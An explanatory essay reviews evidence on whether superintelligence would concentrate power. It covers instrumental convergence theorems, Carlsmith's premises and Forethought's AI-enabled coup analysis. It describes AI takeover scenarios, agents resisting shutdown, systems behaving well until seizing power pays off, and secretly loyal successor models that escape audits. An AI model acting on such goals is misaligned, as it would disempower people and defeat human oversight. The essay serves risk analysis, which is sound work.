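# Superintelligence and the concentration of power: the evidence on whether the transition would go well by default

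## The claim and the terms it uses

Superintelligence, or artificial superintelligence (ASI), is AI that far exceeds the best humans at nearly all cognitive work, including strategy and scientific research. Nobody has built such a system. Some researchers argue that building one could give extreme and lasting power to the system itself or to the few people who control it, and that nobody should assume a good outcome without deliberate effort. Judging whether they are right requires several different kinds of evidence. It also requires defining "power", "extreme" and "by default", because people can seem to disagree about the claim when they are only using these words differently.

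Nielsen (2025), in *ASI existential risk*, uses much the same definition of superintelligence and adds that such systems could act in the physical world as well as think. They would still face the limits of physics, biology, economics and computation. Those limits matter for any argument about power, because a system that designs a better factory in an afternoon would still need time to build it.

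Power is already unequal, but the claim about superintelligence concerns a far greater degree of concentration. According to *Extreme power concentration*, Rose Hadshar's 2025 profile for the careers-advice organisation 80,000 Hours, almost six billion people live in countries without free and fair elections, and the three richest men have a combined wealth of around $1 trillion. But more than two billion people live in electoral democracies, and no company's revenue reaches 1 per cent of world GDP. Walmart has the largest revenue, at $680 billion, which is 0.6 per cent of a world GDP of about $110 trillion, and revenue overstates a retailer's size because most of it goes to suppliers.

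### Power

Much of the discussion starts from the sociologist Max Weber's definition of power as the probability that one actor in a social relationship can "carry out his own will despite resistance". The rest of his sentence, as quoted on the social theory website Social Theory Applied, is "regardless of the basis on which this probability rests". Stead and Hobbs, in *Defining Extreme AI-driven Power Concentration*, adapt this for AI and define power as an actor's ability to secure the outcomes it favours, even when others resist. This wording lets one ask which outcomes an AI system tends to bring about without first settling whether it has a will.

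In everyday use, "power" covers both power to do something, as when a surgeon has the power to restore sight, and power over somebody, which means getting them to do what they otherwise would not. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Feminist Perspectives on Power* (2005) traces power-to back to Thomas Hobbes, who defined power as a person's present means of obtaining some future good, and places Weber and the political scientist Robert Dahl on the side of power-over. Theorists still argue about how the two are related. Steven Lukes and Amy Allen treat power over people as one kind of power-to, the capacity to impose one's will, while Hanna Pitkin and Thomas Wartenberg think the word has two meanings that should not be merged. Lukes also argues that power is a potential its holder may never use, so a ruler who could overrule everybody but leaves them alone still has power over them.

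AI increases people's power to do things, such as find new medicines or run a business with less help. If everyone gained equally, it need not give anyone power over others. The worry is that the gains will be unequal. *The Grammar of Social Power* (2021) treats an agent's social power as a capacity to bring about outcomes with the assistance of some people and despite the resistance of others. Every ruler so far has needed that assistance. If AI workers could supply it instead, soldiers, clerks and taxpayers would lose the leverage that their help gave them.

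Weber left open what power rests on. The sociologist Michael Mann distinguished four sources: ideological power, which works through beliefs and norms; economic power, through production and exchange; military power, through organised force; and political power, through the state's authority to make and enforce rules. People can convert one into another, as when a rich man pays for an election campaign, but the sources are still fairly independent. A senior police official, for example, may have great political power but neither a fortune nor a following. This independence does much to keep power dispersed. AI could weaken it, because persuasive chatbots, automated labour, autonomous weapons and automated administration might all come from the same few suppliers.

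### A test for extreme concentration

Stead and Hobbs call a concentration of power "extreme" only if it meets three conditions: AI lets one actor or a small group acquire power, the actor or group uses that power to severely disempower a majority of people, and the result becomes entrenched in a self-sustaining order that nobody can meaningfully contest or reverse. They mean a majority of the world's population, so a successful AI-enabled coup, in which a small group uses AI to seize one state, could be a large step towards extreme concentration without meeting the definition.

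Acquisition can happen because one developer or country has better AI than everyone else. The gap might open gradually, as a small lead compounds, or rapidly in an intelligence explosion, where AI does the research that improves AI and each advance speeds up the next. It might also open all at once, if somebody hacks the systems, takes them by law or by force, or gives them a secret loyalty, meaning a hidden disposition to serve a particular person or group. An actor can also acquire power through compute, the hardware and processing capacity that AI needs, which a few firms already dominate. And an actor with no better AI than others may still benefit far more from it, perhaps because it has a security service that can use it, or because the structure of the market gives it nearly all the profit. An open-weight model, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run, narrows the gap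 in software but does little to change who owns the compute.

The forms of disempowerment that Stead and Hobbs list are close to Mann's sources. Political disempowerment includes coups, the slow dismantling of democracy from within, corporate capture of regulators, and surveillance of opponents. People lose economic power if income from labour disappears, if a few developers capture the gains, or if one country outgrows the rest of the world. The extreme case of military disempowerment is a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough for its holder to overcome all opposition. Epistemic disempowerment occurs when one actor controls the AI systems people get their information from, and so can influence what they find out and believe.

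AI might break most sharply with the past in how firmly it could entrench power. Heads of state have relied on generals, spies and senior officials who could turn on them, and loyal AI systems could replace those people. Ordinary people have had leverage because they could withhold their labour and because they served in the armed forces, but automation could remove both sources of leverage. Rival states and companies have often forced a change of leadership, which a self-reinforcing lead might prevent. Leaders also die and their successors think differently, whereas the values in an AI system could persist. Finally, a society might come to depend on the systems so heavily that it could not safely switch them off. The general term for such an outcome is lock-in, which means a state of affairs so entrenched that later generations cannot change it.

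The following invented case meets all three conditions. A president places her country's superintelligent systems under her own office. They are two years ahead of anything abroad, and they run the tax service, the police and a drone army on instructions from her and five aides. She stops holding elections at home and dictates terms of trade and defence to other governments, which can neither match nor deter her. There are no soldiers to refuse her orders, and a general strike does her no harm. The systems design their own successors, widen the lead each year, and have instructions to carry on her programme after her death.

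Suppose a company builds superintelligence first. For six years it sells the only AI worth using, takes a tenth of the world's income, and drives down wages in most countries while its lobbyists draft their laws. It has acquired power, and most people have lost a great deal of theirs. But it depends on chips bought from abroad, two rivals catch up in the seventh year, and courts break the company up, which they can do because human officials still carry out their orders. Those years are grim, but the case fails the test for entrenchment because people were able to contest the arrangement and did so.

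The company is easy to judge only because the story includes year seven. An observer in year four would have had to guess. In *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, an analysis of how AI might lead to catastrophe, Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) point out that a failure to recover within some finite period does not show that a loss is permanent. A claim of entrenchment is therefore always partly a prediction, and it is probably the hardest of the conditions to support with evidence. "Severely" and "meaningfully" also have no agreed thresholds, so two careful people could apply the test to the same facts and reach different conclusions.

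A ruler who holds all the power but treats everyone well is harder to classify. Stead and Hobbs write that AI-derived power causes harm only if somebody exercises it in a way that disempowers others. But they define power as an ability, so people who can no longer secure any outcome against the ruler's wishes have already lost their power, however well the ruler treats them. On this reading, a benevolent autocrat whom nobody can challenge meets the test for extreme concentration, and whether the result is bad is a separate question.

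### Two possible holders

Stead and Hobbs write mainly about people who use AI, but an AI system could also hold the power itself. Who would hold it depends largely on alignment, which means that an AI system pursues the goals its designers or users intend. In an AI takeover, a system seizes power while acting on its own goals. In a human takeover, people seize power using AI systems that obey them, and power ends up with the controller, the person or group whose instructions the systems follow. The two threat models match on almost every point.

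| Stage | AI takeover | Human takeover |
|---|---|---|
| Capability | Developers build superintelligence | Developers build superintelligence |
| Direction | It has goals that nobody intended, and seeks power to pursue them | It follows the instructions of a small group |
| Seizure | It takes power for itself | It takes power for the group |

The same abilities, such as hacking, persuasion, strategy and weapons design, could enable either a human takeover or an AI takeover. In a human takeover, the ambition comes from people, but an AI takeover requires some explanation of why software would want power at all. The explanation usually proposed is instrumental convergence, the thesis that agents with very different final goals would seek the same means, such as resources and continued operation.

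Nielsen thinks the debate about existential risk puts too much weight on AI takeover, but he does not propose shifting that weight to human misuse. In his view, the underlying issue is the power that the machines confer, whoever wields it, and he worries that people who find a rogue machine implausible go on to dismiss the whole danger. He seems right that obedient AI does not make this power safe, since perfect alignment would remove the threat of AI takeover but give people who want to misuse AI a reliable tool. Conversely, 80,000 Hours observes that people who suspect their AI is misaligned may hesitate to attempt a power grab with it, in case it turns on them. Who holds the power still matters for prevention, because keeping a disobedient system out of power and restraining the owner of an obedient one require different measures, although some, such as audits for hidden objectives, would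 help with both.

Many scenarios would mix the two, and some involve no seizure. One example is gradual disempowerment, the slow loss of human influence as AI replaces people in the economy, culture and government. It could leave a handful of people in charge, or it could leave power spread among a great many AI systems and no humans. The second outcome would be a disaster for human influence but not, strictly speaking, a concentration of power.

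### What "by default" means

"By default" can mean what happens if nobody makes a special effort to change the outcome, what is most likely to happen once everyone's efforts are taken into account, or what one should presume before seeing the evidence, which determines who has the burden of proof. These senses can give different answers about the same subject without contradiction. Without maintenance, airliners would eventually crash, but any given flight will most probably land safely because engineers do maintain the planes. A regulator still presumes that a new design is unfit to carry passengers until the manufacturer shows otherwise.

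In the claim about superintelligence, "by default" means "without special effort", which makes the claim weaker than it sounds. It means only that a good outcome is not assured if nobody makes that effort. Suppose, with made-up numbers, that the chance of a good outcome is 60 per cent without special effort and 90 per cent with it, and that the effort is as likely as not. The overall chance is then 0.5 × 0.6 + 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.75. A good outcome is probable even without the effort, but anyone who took it for granted would be ignoring a 40 per cent chance of something that might be permanent. 80,000 Hours holds a roughly similar position, calling extreme concentration far from guaranteed but its probability high enough to be very concerning.

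People could dispute what counts as special. Courts enforce competition law and journalists investigate the powerful for reasons unrelated to superintelligence, so it would be strange to define the default as a world in which they all stopped. 80,000 Hours sensibly treats the ordinary regulatory response as part of the default. A treaty or inspection regime designed for superintelligence falls outside it.

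Those who expect the default to be benign have four main grounds for it:

- Rivals stay level, because automating AI research speeds it up only modestly and no developer pulls far enough ahead to overpower the others.
- Institutions adapt, because governments, courts and voters deal with problems as they appear, as governments did when they agreed the Montreal Protocol to protect the ozone layer.
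- Well-designed AI refuses to help, because its developers have trained it to obey the law, and a would-be usurper then has no workforce.
- Secure rulers have no reason to do harm, because someone whom nobody can remove gains nothing from repression and can afford to be generous.

Evenly matched rivals, adaptive institutions or AI that refuses to help might each be enough to prevent extreme concentration. Under the argument about secure rulers, power would still become concentrated, but the result need not be harmful. 80,000 Hours thinks this argument is worth weighing but not especially compelling, since spite and fanaticism could outlast the rational motives for cruelty. Nielsen considers institutional adaptation the sceptics' best reply. He expects it to work well in the short term, and doubts only that capabilities will grow slowly enough for institutions to keep pace. It is less clear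 that AI that refuses belongs on the list, because it is part of the default only if developers would build it that way for ordinary commercial reasons, and 80,000 Hours includes training AI to follow the law among the measures that people still need to take.

Pessimists also bear a burden of proof. Sienicki and Sienicki write that "concentration alone does not establish catastrophe or permanent disempowerment," and they ask anyone who claims otherwise to explain how influence becomes harmful and why the available means of correction fail. They do not regard the wide diffusion of AI as automatically safe either, since it raises separate doubts about whether anyone can monitor and govern powerful capabilities. Evidence for one step of an argument does not establish the next. A company's share of the chip market, for instance, is evidence about the acquisition of power but almost none about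 entrenchment. Similarly, the optimists' observation that rivals are level this year is weak evidence that they would stay level once AI did the research.

Since nobody can observe the transition in advance, all the evidence about it is indirect. Nielsen compares the situation to climate science in the early twentieth century, when Arrhenius and Ångström reached opposite conclusions because they believed different toy models, and he thinks the study of superintelligence is still at that stage. Formal arguments can establish what follows from assumptions about a goal-seeking system, and economic models do the same for leads, growth and wages, but the conclusions of both depend mostly on the assumptions. There are historical records of coups, weapons monopolies and oil states, but none of these cases involved a superintelligence. Measurements of the AI industry show who controls chips and models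 now, experiments show how present systems behave when they have a chance to gain power, and several events of 2026 strained existing checks. Applying any of this evidence to far more capable systems requires extrapolation. Surveys and forecasts collect the judgement of informed people, who can all be wrong in the same direction. Research on the psychology of power has studied people whose power was limited, temporary or insecure, and it is unclear how much they have in common with a ruler whom nobody could ever remove.

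## Formal arguments that a superintelligence would seek power itself

The usual explanation of why software would seek power is instrumental convergence. This is a thesis about agents, which are systems that have goals in the outside world and choose whatever actions they expect to achieve them. The computer scientist Steve Omohundro set out the idea in *The Basic AI Drives* (2008), and the philosopher Nick Bostrom developed it in *The Superintelligent Will* (2012). Bostrom called something a convergent instrumental goal if attaining it would make an agent more likely to succeed "for a wide range of final goals and a wide range of situations".

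Staying in operation is the simplest example. A robot fetching coffee can't deliver it if somebody switches it off, so it has a reason to prevent that even if nobody programmed it to value its own survival. An agent also has a reason to keep its goals as they are, because a later version with different goals would stop working towards the current ones. Better reasoning, better technology and more resources help with almost any project, so agents would have reason to seek those too. Marvin Minsky, a pioneer of AI, imagined a machine that turns the whole planet into computer hardware to prove the Riemann hypothesis, a famous mathematical conjecture.

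The philosopher Christian Tarsney points out in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) that Omohundro and Bostrom hardly use the word "power" in their papers. Later writers made it the general term for survival, resources and intelligence, since all three increase an agent's ability to achieve its goals. Even if the thesis is right, expecting catastrophe also requires believing that developers could not be confident, before deployment, of having trained the tendency away, and that a superhuman agent that valued power would be disastrous for humanity. People who doubt that such training would work often cite Bostrom's orthogonality thesis, that more or less any level of intelligence can go with more or less any final goal. If so, making a system more intelligent does not by itself give it good values or a dislike of power.

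### Carlsmith's six premises

*Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (Carlsmith 2021), a report for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, sets out the argument in six premises and gives a probability for each. The argument concerns what Carlsmith calls APS systems, for "advanced, planning, strategically aware". These systems outperform the best humans at some tasks that bring power, such as science, strategy or persuasion. They also make and carry out plans, and they have a realistic picture of what gaining power over people would achieve. A system could meet this definition without being superintelligent, because a superintelligence would have to excel at nearly everything.

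Much AI misbehaviour does not involve seeking power. Carlsmith describes an AI system that runs an electrical grid and, because of a flaw in its objectives, supplies only one of two towns during certain storms. That could do serious harm, but it would not threaten humanity's future. If the system hacked into other computers to improve its calculations, or resisted engineers who tried to take it off the grid, it would be seeking power, which could pose that larger threat. He expects capable planners that misbehave to seek power as well, because power is useful for achieving objectives "almost by definition". Even in a simple game of hide-and-seek, AI players that OpenAI rewarded only for hiding or finding learned to seize and lock the movable blocks.

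Each probability in the table is conditional on the premises above it being true. All the figures are Carlsmith's own judgements from April 2021, for the period up to 2070.

| Premise | Probability | Why it might be false |
|---|---|---|
| Building APS systems becomes possible and affordable | 65% | AI may progress too slowly |
| There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | Collections of specialised systems may do the same work |
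| It is much harder to build systems that would not seek power in unintended ways than systems that would, but that still look attractive to deploy | 40% | Training against visible power-seeking may go a long way, and tests may expose much of the rest |
| Some deployed systems seek power and together cause over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | Smaller failures will probably have given warning |
| The power-seeking grows until it permanently disempowers nearly everyone | 40% | People may contain it, since $1 trillion is only about six Hurricane Katrinas |
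| This is an existential catastrophe, one that drastically reduces the value of humanity's possible futures | 95% | The AI systems might create something valuable themselves |

The product is 0.65 × 0.80 × 0.40 × 0.65 × 0.40 × 0.95, or about 5 per cent. In May 2022 Carlsmith added a note that his overall estimate had risen above 10 per cent.

The argument depends heavily on the premise that alignment is difficult. Carlsmith worries that machine learning searches for systems that score well on some measure of behaviour, while developers neither directly control nor understand the objectives those systems end up with. A system might also pretend to be better aligned than it is, though he regards this as a fairly specific behaviour that developers would be looking for. He expects less careful developers to deploy their systems despite the risk and to pressure the others to follow.

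Carlsmith's 5 per cent estimate is too unstable to rely on heavily. When he used low and high values for the premises, the result ranged from about 1 to about 40 per cent, and he admits that his central estimate moves between 1 and 10 per cent depending partly on his mood. Long chains of premises may also bias the result downwards, because people are reluctant to call any single step nearly certain. He got about 5 per cent again with a three-premise version, but he was already used to thinking in terms of six premises, which may have influenced the result. The breakdown is more useful than the total because readers can replace the probabilities they disagree with. For example, someone who is sure that APS systems are coming and that companies will want them can set the first two probabilities to 100 per cent, which raises the total to about 10 per cent.

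Two details limit what the argument shows about concentration. First, Carlsmith is concerned with what misaligned systems do "in aggregate", so his conclusion could come true without extreme concentration if power were spread among thousands of AI systems that have little in common. Second, he states instrumental convergence in terms of possible situations. If a planning system would misbehave in pursuit of a bad objective in some physically possible situation, he expects that it would also seek power in some possible situation, but the system might never encounter one. He therefore distinguishes full alignment from practical alignment, which covers only the situations a system encounters, and his 40 per cent figure is about practical alignment.

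### A theorem about optimal policies

Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, tried to settle mathematically whether talk of power-seeking machines merely projects human instincts onto software, as some AI researchers thought. They used Markov decision processes, the standard model in reinforcement learning, where a system learns from rewards by trial and error.

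A Markov decision process resembles a board game for one player. It has a set of states, like positions on the board, and a set of actions, like moves. A transition rule gives the probability of each next state, based only on the current state and the chosen action. A reward function assigns a number to every state and represents the agent's goal. The discount rate, γ, lies between 0 and 1 and determines how much future rewards count, so an agent with γ close to 1 is very patient. A policy specifies what to do in each state, and an optimal policy earns as much discounted reward as any policy can.

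Turner and colleagues define the power of a state as how well an agent could do from there, on average, across many possible goals:

POWER(s, γ) = ((1 − γ) / γ) × E[V*(s, γ) − R(s)]

Here V*(s, γ) is the most discounted reward the agent can expect if it starts in state s, and E is the average over a range of reward functions. The definition subtracts R(s), the reward for already being in s, because the agent has no control over it. The fraction at the front keeps the total from growing without limit as the agent becomes more patient. In the terms of the philosophical debate, this is power to do things rather than power over people, since the model contains no one besides the agent.

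Suppose an agent can shut down, which leads to one lasting outcome, or stay on and choose among three other lasting outcomes. A goal gives each of the four outcomes a random score, and each outcome is equally likely to score highest. Shutting down is then best for a quarter of goals and staying on is best for three quarters, although no goal places special value on survival. If the scores are independent and spread evenly between 0 and 1, the shutdown outcome scores 1/2 on average, while the best of the other three averages 3/4. For a very patient agent, these averages are the POWER of the two positions. If staying on offered 99 outcomes, it would be best for 99 per cent of goals.

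The theorem does not require every goal to be equally likely. If a goal gives different scores to four outcomes, one of which is shutdown, those scores can be arranged in 24 ways. Shutdown gets the top score in 6 of them, and another outcome gets it in the other 18. Turner and colleagues use "most" in this sense: whatever reward function one starts from, at least as many of its rearrangements make one option better as make the other better. They prove that if one set of lasting outcomes contains a copy of another, then for most reward functions an agent that maximises its long-run average reward will do at least as well by ending up in the larger set. An agent that is shut down can reach no other outcome, so most reward functions make it better to avoid shutdown. They illustrate this with the video game Pac-Man. If one keeps the rules of movement but discards the usual scoring, most reward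 functions still make it best not to walk straight into a ghost, because a dead player can reach nothing else.

The result is less sweeping than the paper's title suggests. It describes where agents tend to end up, not how they get there, and seeking POWER along the way can be suboptimal. In one small environment in the paper's appendix, a move leads to a state with more POWER than the alternative, 3/4 against 2/3, but is optimal for only a third of goals because it is a detour for the others. Turner and colleagues also conjecture that patient agents would tend to accumulate resources at the expense of any other agents around them, but they have not proved this and say they do not yet formally understand when seeking POWER disempowers others.

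### From the theorem to trained systems

Turner and colleagues state that their results do not prove that superintelligent systems will seek power. One obstacle is that developers choose rewards to get particular behaviour, rather than drawing an AI system's goals at random. Suppose that training gives a 97 per cent chance of a goal that ranks shutdown first, and a 1 per cent chance for each of the three other outcomes. The chance of a goal that favours staying on is then only 3 per cent, yet 18 of the 24 arrangements of these probabilities still favour staying on. Training could also make power-seeking more likely, because companies have reason to build agents with ambitious, open-ended goals, and power might be more useful for those goals than for an average one.

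The theorem therefore establishes a tendency under stated assumptions. It gives a default only in the sense of a presumption to hold before seeing evidence, and this is strongest for someone who knows nothing about how the system was made. Estimating a probability for an actual system requires knowing which goals training tends to produce and how often the system will be in a position to act on them. Those are empirical questions that more mathematics of this kind will not answer.

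Real systems also do not always act optimally. Turner and Prasad Tadepalli dropped the assumption of optimality in *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022). A decision-maker is retargetable if changing some setting, such as its reward function, redirects it towards different outcomes. In the toy case, suppose a flawed procedure chooses shutdown under some setting, but swapping the rewards around could steer it to any of the other three outcomes. Then for every setting that leads to shutdown, three lead elsewhere, whether or not the procedure finds the best outcome. Turner and Tadepalli show that a wide range of decision procedures are retargetable, including any that depend on the expected utility of outcomes.

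*On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022) extends this reasoning to trained systems. The theory predicts that, for most reward functions, learned policies will tend to seek power insofar as they optimise the reward that developers used to train them.

That condition may not hold. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2025) explain in *Misalignment or misuse?*, citing Turner himself, that reward in reinforcement learning adjusts a system's parameters and need not become something the system aims for. Training might instead produce competing habits that different contexts trigger, much like human snap judgements, with no single goal behind them. They reply that such training does not rule out planning, since a neural network can learn to plan internally, and a generally capable system probably would because planning is so useful. Even habits might include grabbing resources if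 training rewarded that. This reply is a convincing argument that trained systems could seek power, but it does not show that most of them would, as the theorem had seemed to.

Nate Sharadin, another critic, doubts that extreme power is worth the trouble. An agent may achieve its goal better by specialised means or with a moderate amount of power, and trying to disempower humanity has drawbacks as well as benefits. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung answer that a sufficiently superior system would find takeover easy, so the drawbacks would be small. They add that it could pursue power and the specialised means at the same time, and that more resources would always be useful for an open-ended goal such as maximising pleasure, unlike a limited goal such as having fun tonight. Sharadin's objection is strong if the system would have to fight hard for control, but it becomes much weaker as the system's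 superiority makes takeover easier.

David Thorstad (2024), in *What power-seeking theorems do not show*, argues that the leading theorems face five challenges. Tarsney reads him as concluding that the theorems do not show what they are claimed to show and do not strongly support fears of catastrophe. In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, Thorstad (2026) extends his criticism to the leading defences of instrumental convergence in general. He says the argument for existential risk needs a strong version of the thesis, and none of those defences establishes one. Most people would find more money useful for their plans, but very few rob banks. Similarly, showing that power would help an agent falls far short of showing that the agent will take enough power to disempower everyone else.

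The philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow accepts that some instrumental goals are convergent but does not think power is one of them. He also warns against making the thesis true by definition, since power is obviously useful if it just means the ability to pursue one's ends effectively and without sacrifice. Tarsney notes that Gallow and Thorstad both find that the thesis lacks support, but that neither claims to make a comprehensive case that agents would not seek power.

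### When the thesis predicts behaviour

Tarsney thinks the critics have gone slightly too far and tries to state what is right in the thesis using weaker assumptions. Earlier theorems typically assumed that agents maximise a discounted sum of rewards, or that they operate in a special kind of environment, such as one divided into regions among which they allocate resources. He instead considers an agent that maximises expected utility as it moves through a tree of choices and chance events to one of a finite number of outcomes. Its goals are "random" in a minimal sense: no outcome is favoured in advance, no pattern of preferences has zero probability, and the agent is not indifferent between all outcomes.

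Tarsney defines an agent's power as the range of probability distributions over outcomes that it can bring about. If one position offers everything another does and more, a random agent is more likely to choose it. If the position expands what the agent can do in every direction, as extra money or compute might, the agent will choose it with probability 1. Tarsney also compares positions that lead to different outcomes, by checking whether the smaller range would fit inside the larger one if the outcomes were swapped. If it fits with room to spare on every side, a random agent is more likely to choose the larger range, though not certain to. If it only just fits, the agent is at least as likely to choose the larger range as the smaller.

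These results also apply to survival and to gathering information. Survival usually gives an agent a wider range of options than destruction, and information it can get without giving anything up never narrows that range, because the agent can ignore what it learns. An agent may also sacrifice something or take some risk to reach the more powerful position. But most real choices open some options and close others, so neither position offers everything the other does.

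Tarsney proves that no definition of power can rank every pair of positions in a way that predicts what agents with random goals will do. His proof works for any number of outcomes above two. With four outcomes, for example, one position might let an agent rule out any one of them, leaving the other three with a chance of 1/3 each. Another might let it raise the chance of any one outcome to 1/2, leaving the rest with 1/6 each. An agent that likes three outcomes and hates one prefers the first position, because it can rule out the bad outcome and be certain of getting one it likes, whereas the second position gives it only a 5/6 chance. An agent that likes only one outcome prefers the second position, which gives it a chance of 1/2 instead of 1/3. Which position is more powerful depends on what the agent cares about, so we can't predict its choice if we know nothing about its goals.

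The difficulty largely disappears when an agent could get absolute power, the ability to bring about any outcome with certainty. For any agent that maximises expected utility, whatever its goals, no option has a higher expected utility than absolute power. Nobody could have such power in practice, but Tarsney shows that nearly absolute power is nearly as attractive. He concludes that it would tempt most such agents unless their prospects were already very good without it or seeking it had very serious drawbacks. In a world like the present one, where even the most powerful individuals have nothing close to absolute power and trying for more is dangerous, the thesis may be of relatively little use in predicting what agents will do.

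Instrumental convergence is therefore most informative about the systems that would matter most for extreme concentration of power. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, write that a state with a decisive lead in superintelligence could replace the anarchy between states with a hierarchy, and that a superintelligence outside human control "might itself become the hierarch". Whether any system gets that opportunity depends on its lead over rivals and on how well people defend themselves, and the formal results provide no evidence about either.

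An AI system can also gain power without people losing any. Tarsney imagines friends ordering a pizza who are all so deferential that any one of them could choose the toppings. Each then has absolute power over the order, and nobody has lost anything. But when agents want different things and will not defer, one can be sure of getting what it wants only if the others cannot stop it. Some agents might also be averse to seeking power as such. Tarsney thinks that someone who knows nothing about an agent's preferences should consider an attraction to power just as likely, so the possibility of aversion would weaken the prediction that agents will seek power without reversing it. But he does not claim that the goals of real systems will be anything like random, and he is unsure whether aligning them will be hard.

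Whether an agent tries to seize power can depend on its chance of success as well as its goals. Suppose an agent values failure at 0, absolute power at 1, and carrying on as before at 0.6. The expected value of trying to seize power then equals the probability of success, so an attempt is worth making only if that probability is above 60 per cent. With the same goals, the agent would not act on a 20 per cent chance but would act on an 80 per cent chance. Carlsmith describes how a misaligned system with long-term objectives could behave well after deployment for as long as open power-seeking is not worth the risk of detection, and stop behaving well when circumstances change. Good behaviour from a system that could not have seized power is therefore weak evidence about what it would do if it could.

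## Arguments that the people in control could take power

An AI system that reliably obeys its controller has no reason of its own to seize power, but the controller might have one. The arguments for worrying about this share the premise that rulers have always needed soldiers, officials and workers, any of whom could refuse to cooperate. In *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), a report from Forethought, which researches the transition to advanced AI, Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argue that obedient AI would remove that need.

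Established democracies rarely have military coups or coup attempts. Forethought attributes this to soldiers who are loyal to democratic institutions and expect other soldiers to be loyal too. A plotter has to win over many people, any of whom could report the plan. The need for soldiers' cooperation can prevent a coup even when nobody refuses an order, because a general who expects refusals is unlikely to give one.

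The argument requires AI far more capable than what existed when the report came out in April 2025. These systems would outperform the best human experts at weapons development, strategy, persuasion and hacking, and could control robots that do the work of soldiers or labourers. They would also have to be plentiful and cheap. Forethought estimates that by 2030 AI companies could run millions or billions of copies, if each copy needed no more computation than a human brain. It also cites a rough estimate that a humanoid robot costs about $18 an hour to run, and that large-scale production could bring this below $1. The argument applies to democracies as well as dictatorships, and it does not require a single dominant developer, although having one would increase the risk.

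### Loyalty, secrecy and exclusive access

Forethought identifies three risk factors, which differ in who could exploit them and in which existing check they would remove.

| Risk factor | Who could exploit it | Check it would remove |
|---|---|---|
| AI workforces openly loyal to one leader | Heads of state, military commanders and company executives | Subordinates who refuse, delay or report an order |
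| Secret loyalties | Mainly executives of a leading AI project, but also officials, senior employees and foreign governments | Vetting by the institutions that use the systems |
| Exclusive access to the strongest capabilities | Executives and senior officials in charge of a leading project | Rivals and overseers with comparable abilities |

Forethought does not expect AI systems to be openly loyal to a leader by default, because governments and armies will face pressure to use systems that follow the law. But leaders can use their legitimate authority to ask for obedience. In one scenario from its report, a head of state argues that military robots should obey him because he is the commander-in-chief. The developers train the robots to follow both the law and his orders. A foreign threat rushes the process, and nobody decides what the robots should do when the two conflict.

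Deciding whom an AI system should obey would be hard even without time pressure. In a constitutional crisis, a president and a court may disagree about what the law is, so a system trained to "follow the law" would have to choose between them. Preventing a coup might require the system to refuse a commander who insists that his order is legal, and many people would be reluctant to trust software with that decision.

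Loyal systems could do damage without robots. Governments often lack the staff to use their legal powers fully. With cheap AI labour, a leader could watch far more people and selectively enforce minor laws against opponents, with no civil servants to object or talk to journalists. Forethought is especially concerned about institutions meant to restrain the executive, such as electoral commissions.

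In 2025, Forethought judged that it would be very difficult to give a prominent AI system a secret loyalty without anyone noticing. The work took a lot of skilled labour, and the deceptive behaviour that researchers had trained was basic and easy to discover. Once AI does the research, however, an executive could order the work without involving any employees, and each generation of systems could pass the loyalty on to the next. An army might test the systems it buys carefully, but years after the loyalty was introduced. Forethought accepts that detection will improve too, but auditors may have weaker AI than the company they are inspecting, or too little access to its models, and researchers have only begun to test how well audits find hidden objectives.

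If everyone had equally capable AI, a small group would still find it hard to take over a country. But Forethought expects fewer projects to have the most capable AI, and fewer people inside each project to have access to it. Fewer organisations will be able to afford the largest training runs, governments may merge projects for security, and the first company to automate its research may pull ahead, although estimating how far requires economic models. Many researchers inside a project now have access to the best models because they need them for their work. If AI takes over that work, only the people at the top will need access.

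Safety measures could narrow access further. The more dangerous a capability is, the stronger the case for keeping it from the public and most employees. But a chief executive or head of state may be able to demand an exemption, so sensible restrictions meant to stop terrorists could make a coup easier. Exclusive access is the only one of the three risk factors that does not depend on governments and armies already using AI widely.

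The risk factors reinforce one another. In Forethought's main illustration, the US government merges all advanced AI development into one project. Its director gradually replaces his researchers with AI systems that answer only to him. He comes to fear what the Pentagon will do with the technology, so he has these systems make all their successors secretly loyal to him. Nobody outside the project has AI good enough to detect these loyalties, and by the time he acts, the armed forces depend on his systems. Each step is plausible, but the scenario requires many of them. A second project of similar ability, human researchers who kept their jobs, or armed forces with several AI suppliers might have stopped him.

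### The claim that democracy ends by default

Forethought thinks that countermeasures could reduce the risk of a coup to a very low level. A more pessimistic essay, *By strong default ASI will end liberal democracy*, concludes that superintelligence would lead to a de facto global dictatorship even if researchers solve alignment, and even if a democracy builds it first. Its argument comes down to four premises:

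1. Liberal democracy depends on a balance of power in which no individual bad actor can do too much damage.
2. Whoever controls an ASI can defeat any opposition.
3. Unless something unusual happens, a small group will control the first ASI.
4. A group that can defeat any opposition does not have to respect anyone's rights, so civil liberties would last only as long as it allowed them.

The essay imagines that DARPA, the US military's research agency, builds the first artificial superintelligence (ASI) and the head of the programme decides to seize power. If the president sends troops to capture the data centres, the ASI defeats them. If Congress orders the agency to hand over control, the agency refuses, and Congress is even less able than the president to force it. People might still vote, publish and protest after this, but only with the permission of whoever controls the ASI.

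The argument depends almost entirely on the premise that the controller could defeat any opposition. The essay relies on existing arguments that a misaligned ASI could defeat humanity, on the grounds that an obedient one would have the same abilities. That seems right, but the premise holds only for a controller without a near-equal rival. If two developers reached superintelligence within days of each other, neither could count on winning, and the result might be a standoff between two small groups. That would be worse than liberal democracy, but it would not be a global dictatorship. The argument also requires that the head of the programme be able to act alone. If the system obeyed only a committee, he would need the agreement of colleagues, some of whom might refuse.

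The essay allows that democracy might survive if AI progresses slowly. This would require that many people control AI at every stage and that no new generation can overpower all the copies of the previous one. Suppose, as a simplification, that an actor's strength is its compute multiplied by the quality of its AI. If a developer with 10 per cent of the world's compute keeps a new model to itself while everyone else runs the old model on the other 90 per cent, the developer can win only if the new model is more than nine times as good. A threefold improvement would leave the developer much weaker than everyone else combined, but a twentyfold improvement would make it more than twice as strong.

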